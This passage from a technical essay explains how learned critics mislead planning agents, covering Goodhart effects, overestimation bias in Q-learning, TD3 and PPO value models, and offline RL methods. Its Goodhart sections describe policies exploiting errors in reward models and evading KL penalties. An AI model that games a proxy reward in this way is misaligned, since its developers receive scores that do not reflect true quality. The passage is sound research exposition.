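The predictions have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the apparent gain is M_N√(1 + σ²). On average, only 1/(1 + σ²) of any apparent gain is real, because that is the share of the predictions' variance that comes from true differences between plans. The worst critic in the table therefore has the largest apparent gain and the smallest real gain.

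The optimism shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because estimation errors are then less likely to decide which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with estimation errors of standard deviation 1. The expected disappointment was 0.85 when the options were equally good, 0.54 when neighbouring options differed by 1, and 0.07 when they differed by 3. These figures come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a mistake in the simulation program. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

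Their Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, shrinking noisier estimates more. If all the errors have the same spread, this corrects the predicted value of the chosen plan without changing which plan is chosen, but the choice can change when some predictions are noisier than others. A plan that looks 3 better than average, with σ = 3, has an expected real gain of 0.3, while one that looks 2 better, with σ = 1, has an expected real gain of 1. It is hard to know σ for each plan, so researchers have tried to estimate it from the disagreement among several critics.

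### Noise and unfamiliar states

Goodhart's law covers at least two effects. The table above shows one of them, the selection of noise, often called *regressional* Goodhart. The chosen plan turns out worse than the critic predicted, but it is still better on average than a plan chosen at random, and more search still helps. With σ = 3, going from 100 plans to 1,000 raises the real gain from 0.8 to 1.0, while the apparent gain rises from 7.9 to 10.3.

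In the *extremal* form, search reaches plans for which the critic's prediction is unrelated to the cost. Suppose the critic is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000, whose costs average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining plan leads somewhere unlike anything in the training data. Its actual cost is 20, but the critic predicts 5.

| Plans compared | Chance of including a bad plan | Average true cost of the chosen plan |
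|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.6 |
| 30 | 3% | 8.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 15.1 |

Searching up to about 30 plans helps the agent, but searching more makes it worse off, even though the critic's average error over all plans is only 0.015. This would never happen if the critic's errors were normal noise with the same spread for every plan. The remedy is also different, because shrinking every prediction by the same fraction would leave the bad plan ranked first. The designers need to train the critic on the states where it makes these errors or keep the planner away from them.

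### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether noise alone can cancel the benefit of search depends on how often very large errors occur. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of true utility and error, much as apparent gain is the sum of real gain and error.

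A plan with an apparent gain of at least 11 might have no real gain and an error above 11, or a real gain of 1 and an error above 10. With standard normal errors, an error above 11 is about 40,000 times less likely than one above 10, so a high score is strong evidence of a real gain. If the probability of an error above x is instead x⁻³, an error above 11 is 75% as likely as one above 10, so a high score is almost no evidence of a real gain.

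Kwa and colleagues proved two results about average utility as the scores of the selected options grow without limit. Average utility falls back to that of an option picked at random if the errors are independent of utility, meet a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors have light enough tails and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without bound.

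They also considered training with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a policy's behaviour has moved from its starting point. Language model developers use this penalty to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward. With heavy-tailed scores, a policy can raise its average score by any amount while the penalty stays close to zero, by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an outcome with an enormous score. That part of the proof doesn't require independence.

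The reassuring results depend heavily on the error being independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is standard normal, the error has a variance of 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and there is no error otherwise. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of utility. They state that selecting extreme scores drives average utility to 0, but the correct limit is 1, because utilities near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score and so make up more and more of the selected cases. The example still supports their point, since utility would have grown without limit if the errors had been independent.

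Kwa and colleagues found that sampled scores from two reward models, networks trained to rate a language model's answers, looked mostly light-tailed. Yet Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found in earlier experiments that strong optimisation against reward models reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility are statistically dependent in practice.

Several later papers have refined the theory. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They show that the tail of the discrepancy's distribution determines which one holds. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment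 under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) contains a partial reply to Kwa and colleagues. It shows that *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, can't reach unlimited scores with negligible KL divergence, even under many heavy-tailed distributions. But this result limits only the score, and an agent could reach that limit without any real gain.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens to real quality in best-of-n when the true utility is bounded. Bounded utility fits LeCun's agent better, since intrinsic cost has a minimum.

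| Distribution of errors | Result as the number of candidates grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, same spread for all candidates | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off between average and best |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t) | Returns to the average |
| Normal, spread varies with true quality | Approaches the quality at which the spread is greatest |

The last row is the most worrying for a learned critic. An agent that usually avoids high-cost states gathers little data about them, so the critic's errors probably vary most in those states. Searching over very many plans would then favour high-cost ones and do worse than picking at random, even without heavy-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues simulated this pattern and saw quality fall below the random level, even in one case where the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

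### Where a wrong score starts to hurt

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the turning point geometrically. They describe a policy by how much discounted time it spends on each action in each state. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of those times, and the possible combinations form a solid with flat faces. As a policy steadily improves, it moves through this solid until it hits a face, then slides along it.

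For example, suppose each hour at the dock saves a robot 1 unit of cost and each hour in the sun adds 0.2, but a faulty score counts each hour in the sun as saving 0.5. The robot improves its score fastest by adding two hours at the dock for every hour in the sun, which lowers the true cost by 1.8. Once it can't spend any more time at the dock, it can raise its score only by spending more time in the sun, and each extra hour there adds 0.2 to the true cost.

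Karwowski and colleagues tested pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They built the proxies by blending randomly generated rewards, so the figure doesn't predict how often a trained critic would fail.

They also derived a stopping rule, which treats the two rewards as vectors separated by an angle of at most θ. The agent should stop when its gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the robot's case the angle is 38° and the threshold is 0.69. Moving towards the dock and the sun together gains 1.12 per unit, and sliding towards the sun gains 0.5, so the robot stops on reaching the limit at the dock. If an hour in the sun had really saved 0.2, a robot given only the 38° bound would still have stopped there and missed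 the benefit. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Their proxy is a wrong reward, so it is more like a badly written intrinsic cost than a bad critic. But the same geometry applies to a planner with a fixed critic, because a plan's score is also a weighted sum over the states the plan may lead to. If the critic keeps learning, the score's direction changes and the rule's guarantee no longer holds.

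### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the point at which optimisation turns harmful "cannot be located ex ante". They argue that whether optimisation helps or harms depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the developers' true goal and the proxy, and that nobody can know this tail because nobody can express the true goal as a formula. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

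That premise doesn't hold for the gap between a critic and a fixed cost, because the designers wrote the intrinsic cost as a formula. The agent can therefore carry out plans, add up the costs and measure the critic's errors. The premise may still hold for the gap between the intrinsic cost and what the owners want.

Measured errors can be enough to set a useful limit on how many answers to compare. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward models and tasks, with 32 answers per question, each marked correct or incorrect. In six combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. They used half of the data to choose the limit and the other half to test it. In those six cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over always comparing 32.

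Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for the breaking point. Suppose good plans look better than bad ones by d on average, but predictions for bad plans are more spread out. If the predictions for each group are normal, the best-looking bad plan catches up with the best-looking good one at roughly

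N* = exp(d² / (2(σ_bad − σ_good)²))

plans. With d = 2, σ_good = 1 and σ_bad = 1.6, N* is about 260. But it is about 3,000 if σ_bad is 1.5, and 59 if σ_bad is 1.7, so a small error in measuring the spread moves the breaking point enormously. Yano and colleagues estimate these quantities from the scores alone by assuming that the higher-scoring group is the correct one. Their stopping rule improved accuracy on datasets where too much search did harm, but they warn that it may not suit scores that don't separate into two such groups.

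No test can rule out a breaking point beyond the number of plans tested. In the example with one bad plan in 1,000, a trial of 100 plans has a 90% chance of containing no bad plan. Gui and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulation with a mildly heavy-tailed distribution, where quality was still rising at 512 candidates even though they had proved that it must eventually return to the average. A planner that adjusts its actions by following gradients is harder still to test, because it doesn't draw plans at random and nobody knows how many random draws its search is equivalent to. The claim by Maier and colleagues is therefore too strong for errors that the agent can sample, but close to right for errors too rare to appear in the sample.

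### What keeps the effect small

Comparing fewer plans reduces the optimism, but it also reduces the real gain. When true costs and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, cutting the number of plans from 100 to 10 lowers the average optimistic error from 1.8 to 1.1, and the real gain falls by the same amount. More accurate predictions reduce the optimism without reducing the real gain.

Errors shared by all plans don't change the ranking, so if the errors of any two plans have a correlation of ρ, the optimism in the opening example is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 plans and ρ = 0.9, the optimism falls from 2.5 to 0.8. Plans that end in similar states probably share much of their error. But when a whole group of plans shares an optimistic error that the alternatives lack, the planner will choose from that group every time.

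Fresh feedback counteracts the bias because the robot tries the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and so tends to find the critic's largest optimistic errors first. In the opening example with 100 plans, it tries the one with a predicted cost of about 7.5 and finds that the actual cost is 10. If the critic corrects only that prediction, the next plan has a predicted cost of about 7.9, and the robot has to try about half of the plans before none has a predicted cost below 10. A neural network might reach that point sooner by correcting similar plans at the same time, or it might spoil predictions that were already right. Pessimistic errors can persist because the robot has no reason to try a plan whose predicted cost is too high. Feedback also doesn't help if the first bad plan wrecks the robot.

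## Experiments in which the agent keeps learning from its own actions

When an agent can act, an experimenter can test its critic by recording the critic's prediction for a state, letting the agent continue under its current policy, and comparing the prediction with the total discounted reward that follows. With γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 500 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the run can stop there. If outcomes are random, the experimenter averages over repeated runs. The difference, expressed as cost, is the divergence, such as the robot's −0.54 at A.

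This comparison covers only the states the agent enters and the actions it takes there. If the critic wrongly predicted a cost of 3 at C, where the true cost is 0.7, the robot would keep driving through B and the error would never appear in the results. Averaging over many states can also hide errors, because a prediction that is 5 too high cancels one that is 5 too low.

### Overestimation in Atari games

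Thrun and Schwartz derived the optimistic bias of Q-learning in 1993, but how common the bias was in practice remained unclear for two decades. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, measured it in DQN, a deep network that learns to play Atari games from the screen by Q-learning. They trained DQN on 49 games, for 200 million frames each. At intervals they let it play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest action value it predicted at each step. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and computed the discounted sum of rewards that followed each state. An unbiased critic's final predictions would have matched those sums. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by amounts that ranged from slight to enormous.

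*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* tested whether DQN's overestimates did any harm by changing only the training target. To compute its targets, DQN chooses and scores the next action with an older copy of its network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and uses the older copy only to score it. Its predictions were much closer to the actual returns, and the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its predictions rose sharply.

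The effect varied a lot between games. DQN played Pong optimally despite overestimating slightly, and switching to Double DQN lowered the Centipede score from 63% to 21%. The score is also an imperfect test of the critic. The researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so the critic learned to predict clipped rewards, and even a perfect critic might not have led to the most points.

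Double DQN removed only part of the bias because the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two value functions, each supplying the other's targets. This reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN overall across 57 games.

### The lower of two predictions

A robot that sets its joint forces continuously cannot pick the best action from a short list. DDPG, a standard method for such tasks, instead trains a policy network to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that DDPG's critic also clearly overestimates returns. For two simulated walking robots, they compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that started from states in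 the agent's memory and followed the current policy.

The Double DQN remedy hardly helped, because the policy changes so slowly that the older network is almost the same as the current one. Training two separate critics worked better. But both learned from the same memory and from each other's predictions, so their errors weren't independent. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore built TD3, which trains as follows:

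1. It draws a past step from memory, consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state.
2. A slowly updated copy of the policy picks the next action, and TD3 adds a little noise so that a narrow peak in the critic's predictions has less influence.
3. Slowly updated copies of the two critics each predict the value of that action.
4. TD3 takes the lower prediction, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward.
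5. Both critics train towards this one target.
6. After every second update of the critics, the policy changes so as to raise the first critic's prediction.

TD3 computes its target from the lower of two critics' predictions of future reward, which is equivalent to using the higher of two predicted costs. If the reward is 1, the critics predict 10 and 12, and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

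Taking the lower of two critics' predictions can introduce a pessimistic error. If both predictions are right on average and have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one averages 0.56 below the true value. This bias cancels only if the policy's preference for overrated actions has already raised both predictions by that much. If the same shortfall recurred at every later step, bootstrapping with γ = 0.99 would compound it to about 56. Fujimoto and colleagues accept the risk because the policy avoids underrated actions, so errors in the values of those actions tend not to spread. But avoiding underrated actions may make the agent miss a good one, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats TD3's underestimation as a problem to correct.

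The average returns over ten runs show how much the minimum mattered on each simulated robot.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |

On Ant it made the difference between success and failure, while on HalfCheetah it made none worth mentioning.

Another of their experiments separated the critic's own learning from its effect on the policy. When they held the policy fixed on Hopper, the critic's predictions settled at similar values no matter how quickly the copies that supply its targets changed. Fast-changing copies made the predictions diverge only once the policy was also learning from the critic, so bootstrapping alone didn't cause the failure here. An inaccurate critic makes the policy worse, and a worse policy then produces larger overestimates.

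### How often predictions run away

In the two-state example of the deadly triad, the predictions grow forever although every cost is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* tested how common this is in deep networks by running 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, with three runs per game for each variant, or 57,456 runs in all. Rewards were clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. A run counted as *soft divergence* if any prediction went beyond that limit.

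No run's value estimates grew without limit, but they exceeded the largest possible return in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning and roughly 10% of runs with double Q-learning. Each part of the "deadly triad" (function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning) affected this rate.

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| 10 real rewards in each target instead of 1 | 94% → 21% |
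| Larger network | 53% → 67% |
| Training more often on steps with large errors | 52% → 77% |

Under plain Q-learning, larger networks gave more unrealistic predictions but still achieved the best scores. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable.

Predictions often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The same can happen in the two-state example. If the critic predicts w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and training adjusts both u and w, the predictions grow at first and then shrink to the correct value of zero.

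Runs with unrealistic predictions generally played worse. Some had predictions of around 1,000 but still played reasonably well, presumably because the critic ranked the actions in roughly the right order. These percentages count only the largest errors, since a critic that predicts 90 for a state worth 5 is still under the limit of 100.

### Large critics and lost plasticity

Later researchers trained bigger critics and updated them more often per step of experience, which speeds up learning but exposes two further problems. A critic can *overfit*, fitting its stored experience well but new experience badly. It can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning. Even when the intrinsic cost is fixed, the critic's targets change whenever its predictions or the policy change. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) explains that the critic then has to keep overwriting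 its features (the patterns its inner layers respond to), until many of its units stop responding. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which changing data and targets shrink the signals that drive learning.

In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) compared overestimation, overfitting and loss of plasticity across more than 60 agent designs and 14 simulated robot tasks. They measured overestimation by comparing the critic's predictions with the average return of five runs, and overfitting by dividing the critic's error on fresh experience by its error on training data. Overestimation and signs of lost plasticity were both associated with poor performance, but how strongly depended heavily on the task.

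Surprisingly, *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates often made agents that used normalisation worse. Periodically resetting the whole network, a remedy for lost plasticity, also reduced overestimation and overfitting. No remedy worked best on every task. Layer normalisation was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did very poorly on a set of robot-arm tasks.

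*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) investigated the source of overfitting by adding a passive critic, which learned from the main critic's targets but had no influence on the agent. Enlarging the main critic reduced the passive critic's error on fresh data much more than enlarging the passive critic did. Most of the overfitting therefore came from poor targets, which a small critic produces when it generalises badly to new states.

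Lost plasticity may be less dangerous than it looks. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) carried out 612 training runs, mostly with very wide critics that had no normalisation. They stopped a run once its loss or predictions exploded. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant, yet the agent kept improving and no run exploded. On Walker2d, 31 of 64 runs exploded, although all 64 differed only in their random starting conditions.

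When two runs were compared, the one whose predictions grew faster in the first 10,000 steps of learning exploded sooner 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. The share of dormant units predicted explosions no better than chance. With layer normalisation, none of 32 Walker2d runs exploded, compared with 17 of 32 without it, but the median return was lower with it. Bu and colleagues chose these critics as a stress test, and networks of standard size kept their predictions bounded.

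*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, had found that in agents that learn from images, the critic's loss of plasticity was the main cause of slow learning, and that plasticity lost early in training could not be recovered. An agent that learns from joint positions has less to extract from its input, which may explain why it can do without so many units.

Most recent designs for large critics normalise the network. On a peg-insertion task, *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a critic without normalisation failed almost entirely, but that the choice between two kinds of normalisation mattered little. *FlashSAC* (2026) combines normalisation with another common change, training the critic by classification. Instead of predicting one number, the critic divides the range of possible values into bins and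 gives each a probability. If it gives 70% to a bin centred on 10 and 30% to one centred on 20, its prediction is 13. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted classification because a few extreme targets can dominate a squared error. The designers have to fix the range in advance, which also keeps predictions from growing without limit. The predictions can still be wrong, and *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the usual classification loss can itself bias the estimates.

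In large critics, optimistic error looks more like a symptom than the main fault, although it is still common and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) treats it as the problem to solve. If choosing overrated actions were the main cause, taking the minimum of two critics' estimates should work better than a general remedy such as layer normalisation, but it didn't in the tests by Nauman and colleagues. The evidence points to unstable training on targets that the network itself generates. It is unclear how much of this is overfitting and how much is stale features, since a remedy for one usually changes the other.

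### Value models in language-model training

Developers often train language models on mathematics with a fixed reward. A program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In PPO, a widely used training method, a separate *value model* predicts this reward after every token, or piece of text. The program's check corresponds to the intrinsic cost, and the value model corresponds to the critic.

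PPO fails badly when a language model has to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance traced the failure to the value model. Developers usually initialize the value model from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The researchers plotted the value model's predictions by token position and found that they were too low for early tokens relative to later ones.

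PPO gives each token an *advantage*, which is the sum of later rises in predicted value, with a rise l steps later multiplied by λˡ (usually λ = 0.95). Suppose the prediction rises by d with every token merely because the answer is closer to being finished. From these rises alone, a token with 100 more to come gets an advantage of about 20d, and one with five to come gets 4.5d. Training therefore favours early tokens whether or not they help. Yuan and colleagues then saw the model's answers become much shorter and its accuracy fall, which they blame on this bias.

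The same λ also weakens the value model's training. The final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the target for a token 100 places earlier, and practically none for a token 1,000 places earlier. An early token's target therefore consists almost entirely of the value model's own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They first trained the value model on the outcomes of answers from a fixed policy, then set its λ to 1 so that it always learned from the actual reward. The policy's λ stayed below 1 to reduce noise. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

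| Training method | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained value model | 29.4% |
| The same, with λ = 1 for the value model | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no value model | 35.8% |

The differences are large, though the table doesn't show how much repeated runs varied. Pretraining the value model for longer didn't always help. In a separate comparison, the score rose from 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150. The researchers attributed the drop to overfitting.

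GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1, avoids the problem by dropping the learned critic. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1, and two of eight are right, the average is −0.5, so a right answer is 1.5 above it and a wrong one 0.5 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the advantages. The group's average contains sampling noise but no errors from a trained predictor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes a general tradeoff in which a critic reduces noise but adds bias. When the reward is a single reliable check at the end, the noise may be a smaller problem than the bias.

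GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same attempt. It also requires returning to exactly the same starting point, which is easy for a language model but usually impossible for a robot. Some researchers are still trying to improve the critic instead. For example, *Start Classifying* (2026) applies classification training to value models for language.

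In *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) remove the critic from an agent closer to LeCun's, with a known reward function and a learned world model. Their method simulates a fixed number of steps and works backwards through them to calculate how each action affects later costs. They report better control than several methods with critics. But costs beyond the last simulated step don't affect the choice of action unless the designers supply a score for the final state, and LeCun's agent needs its critic to predict those costs.

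### How much correction comes from acting

Acting gives an agent the evidence it needs to correct its critic, but much of that evidence may never reach the critic. DQN played 200 million frames of each game, and its value estimates were still too high in all 49. Suppose the true reward is 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, so the future is worth 100. In a one-step target, only 1 of those 100 comes from experience, and the other 99 come from the critic's own prediction. With ten real rewards in the target, 9.6 comes from experience, and with the full outcome, all 100 does. This fits both the fall in soft divergence from 94% to 21% and the gain from setting λ to 1 in language-model training. LeCun's simple scheme, which trains the critic on stored costs, has the same advantage.

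The agents in these experiments could also fail thousands of times without harm, because the simulator restarted or the model moved on to the next question, whereas one bad plan can wreck a real robot.

Even a long record of accurate predictions covers only the situations the agent brings about itself. To test DQN elsewhere, van Hasselt and colleagues started it from 100 positions per game taken from a human expert's play. Its median score fell from 93.5% with the usual start to 47.5%, and Double DQN's fell from 114.7% to 88.4%. These games lasted up to 30 minutes instead of five, so the new positions may not account for the whole drop.

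## Experiments in which the critic must judge actions absent from its data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour, such as logs from human drivers or an older controller, and doesn't act in the world until training is over. Developers choose this approach where trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous. If the critic misjudges an action that the record doesn't contain, the agent can't try the action and find out its true cost, so nothing in training corrects the mistake.

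### One update with an untried action

Suppose the record comes from a driver who always steered the robot from A through B to the dock. Q(s, a) is the critic's prediction of the discounted cost from state s onwards if the robot takes action a there. At B the driver always used the ramp, and the critic correctly predicts Q(B, ramp) = 1. The robot could also have taken the stairs, but it would have fallen, at a true cost of 6. The record contains no falls, and the critic happens to predict Q(B, stairs) = 0.2.

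Q-learning then trains on the recorded step from A to B:

1. It reads off the critic's predictions at B, which are 1 for the ramp and 0.2 for the stairs.
2. It takes the lower one, 0.2.
3. It computes the target for A as 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18.
4. It moves the prediction for A from the correct 1.9 towards 1.18.

If another state with a cost of 1 comes just before A, that state's target then falls from 2.71 to 2.06. Every cost in the record is correct, and so is the prediction for the ramp. No recorded step begins with the stairs, so training never computes a target for the stairs prediction. That prediction can still drift downwards along with the prediction for A, through the same loop as in the deadly triad. Once training ends, the robot takes the stairs, and its true cost from A is 6.4 instead of the predicted 1.18.

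Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term *extrapolation error* for the errors a critic makes when the policy it evaluates chooses actions that are rare or missing in the data. The critic may predict costs that are too high or too low for these actions, but choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost favors underestimates.

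LeCun's simple training scheme avoids this update, but his planner would still have to use the critic to score end states unlike any in the record. Simulating the stairs first might not help either, because a world model trained on the same record, which contains no falls, may not predict one.

### Two agents with the same experience

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much harm this does with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. One DDPG agent gathered data by controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and an offline agent trained on that data with the same algorithm. They ran this experiment under three data conditions.

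| Data for the offline agent | Its score | Its value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 million steps of the gatherer's training, with a lot of random noise in the actions | Well below the gatherer's | Highly unstable |
| Each step as the gatherer took it, with both agents training on the same data | Below the gatherer's in every trial | Diverged, while the gatherer's stayed stable |
| 1 million steps from a fully trained expert | Failed to learn | Diverged rapidly |

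The shared data give the cleanest comparison, because the agents differed only in their random starting networks and in which of them chose the actions. When the gatherer's critic rated an action too highly, the gatherer tended to take it, and the worse-than-predicted result entered the data. The offline agent's critic overrated other actions, which the gatherer had no particular reason to try.

Expert data contain few mistakes, so they hardly show what mistakes lead to. A small example from the same paper shows the problem without a neural network. In state 0, action R earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, action L earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The data contain only this cycle, which is the best possible behaviour. A classical method estimates an action's value from examples of that action in similar states. It has only one example of each action, so with γ = 0.9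 it values R at 5.26 and L at 4.74 in both states. The agent therefore chooses R in state 1 too, where it earns nothing, and never gets back to state 0.

Poor data did no harm when they covered enough of the task. On two toy problems, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from 5,000 steps of purely random actions.

These results concern older methods designed for agents that act. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that gathered the data. Researchers have since developed many methods for fixed data, most of which rely on one of three ideas.

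### Keeping the policy near the data

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a method called BCQ. A generative model learns which actions the data contains in each kind of state and proposes ten actions. A small network may adjust each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one the critic rates best. The method is plain imitation with one proposal and Φ = 0, and becomes Q-learning with unlimited proposals and adjustments.

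BCQ matched or beat the data-gathering policy in every task. In one task, the data were 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions, and BCQ did much better than that expert. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on expert data, scores fell and the value estimates became less stable, as expected if extrapolation error were the cause. They also proved that in a finite world without randomness, a policy that takes only recorded actions has no extrapolation error.

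A simpler version adds a penalty for leaving the record. In terms of cost, the policy chooses a to minimise

Q(s, a) + α‖a − a_record‖²

This is the core of SAC+BC, one of the methods tested by Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*.

The drawback is that the policy also stays near bad actions. Suppose the recorded steering angle is 0, the best angle is 1, and the critic correctly predicts a cost of (a − 1)². The policy then settles at a = 1/(1 + α), so with α = 3 it moves only a quarter of the way to the best angle.

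### Making the critic pessimistic

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the critic instead. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) aims for a lower bound on true reward, which means predicting too much cost rather than too little. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes out the training loss, which in terms of cost is

prediction error + α(average Q over recorded actions − average Q over sampled actions)

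The sampled actions may come from any distribution, such as a uniform one. At B, with the ramp and the stairs sampled equally often, the bracket is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Raising the prediction for the stairs from 0.2 to 3 reduces it to 1 − 2 = −1. The prediction error keeps the prediction for the ramp near its target of 1, but the stairs have no target, so nothing offsets the increase. The critic then prefers the ramp, and the false 0.2 no longer propagates to A.

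But the penalty would also raise the predicted cost of a safe shortcut. If the record contains only detours, a large α keeps the robot on them, and a small α may leave the predicted cost of the stairs too low. Designers can't find the right α by trial in the real world without defeating the purpose of learning offline.

In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce this excess pessimism by including several recorded costs in each target, which brings the critic's estimates closer to the true value of the recorded behaviour. Kim and Oh report consistent gains over one-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and a guarantee of doing at least as well as the policy that produced the data.

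### Never asking about untried actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), trains the critic without ever consulting it on an action outside the record. It learns a second function V(s), an estimate of the cost of the better recorded actions in state s, and trains Q(s, a) towards c + γV(s′). V itself minimises the average over recorded actions of

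w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where w is τ for actions that cost less than V(s) and 1 − τ for those that cost more. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the lowest cost among the recorded actions.

Suppose two actions at a junction appear equally often in the record, with costs of 1 and 3. With τ = 0.9, V is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, close to the cost of the better action. If only one driver in ten chose the better action, the weights 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1 are equal, so V is 2. If nobody chose it, V is 3. The method therefore loses accuracy as good actions become rare, and it can't discover a good action that is missing from the record.

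Designers can raise τ to compensate, but V then depends on the few lowest predictions, which are the most likely to be optimistic errors. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ cut IQL's total score by 16.2%.

The agent still needs a policy. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train the policy to imitate each recorded action with a weight of exp(β(V − Q)), when Q and V are costs. With β = 1, the action with a cost of 1 gets about seven times the weight of the one with a cost of 3. Park and colleagues instead trained IQL's policy to choose actions for which the critic predicts a low cost, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, because earlier work had found that this scales better. The critic must then judge untried actions again, but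 only after it has finished learning from its targets.

### Whether more data is enough

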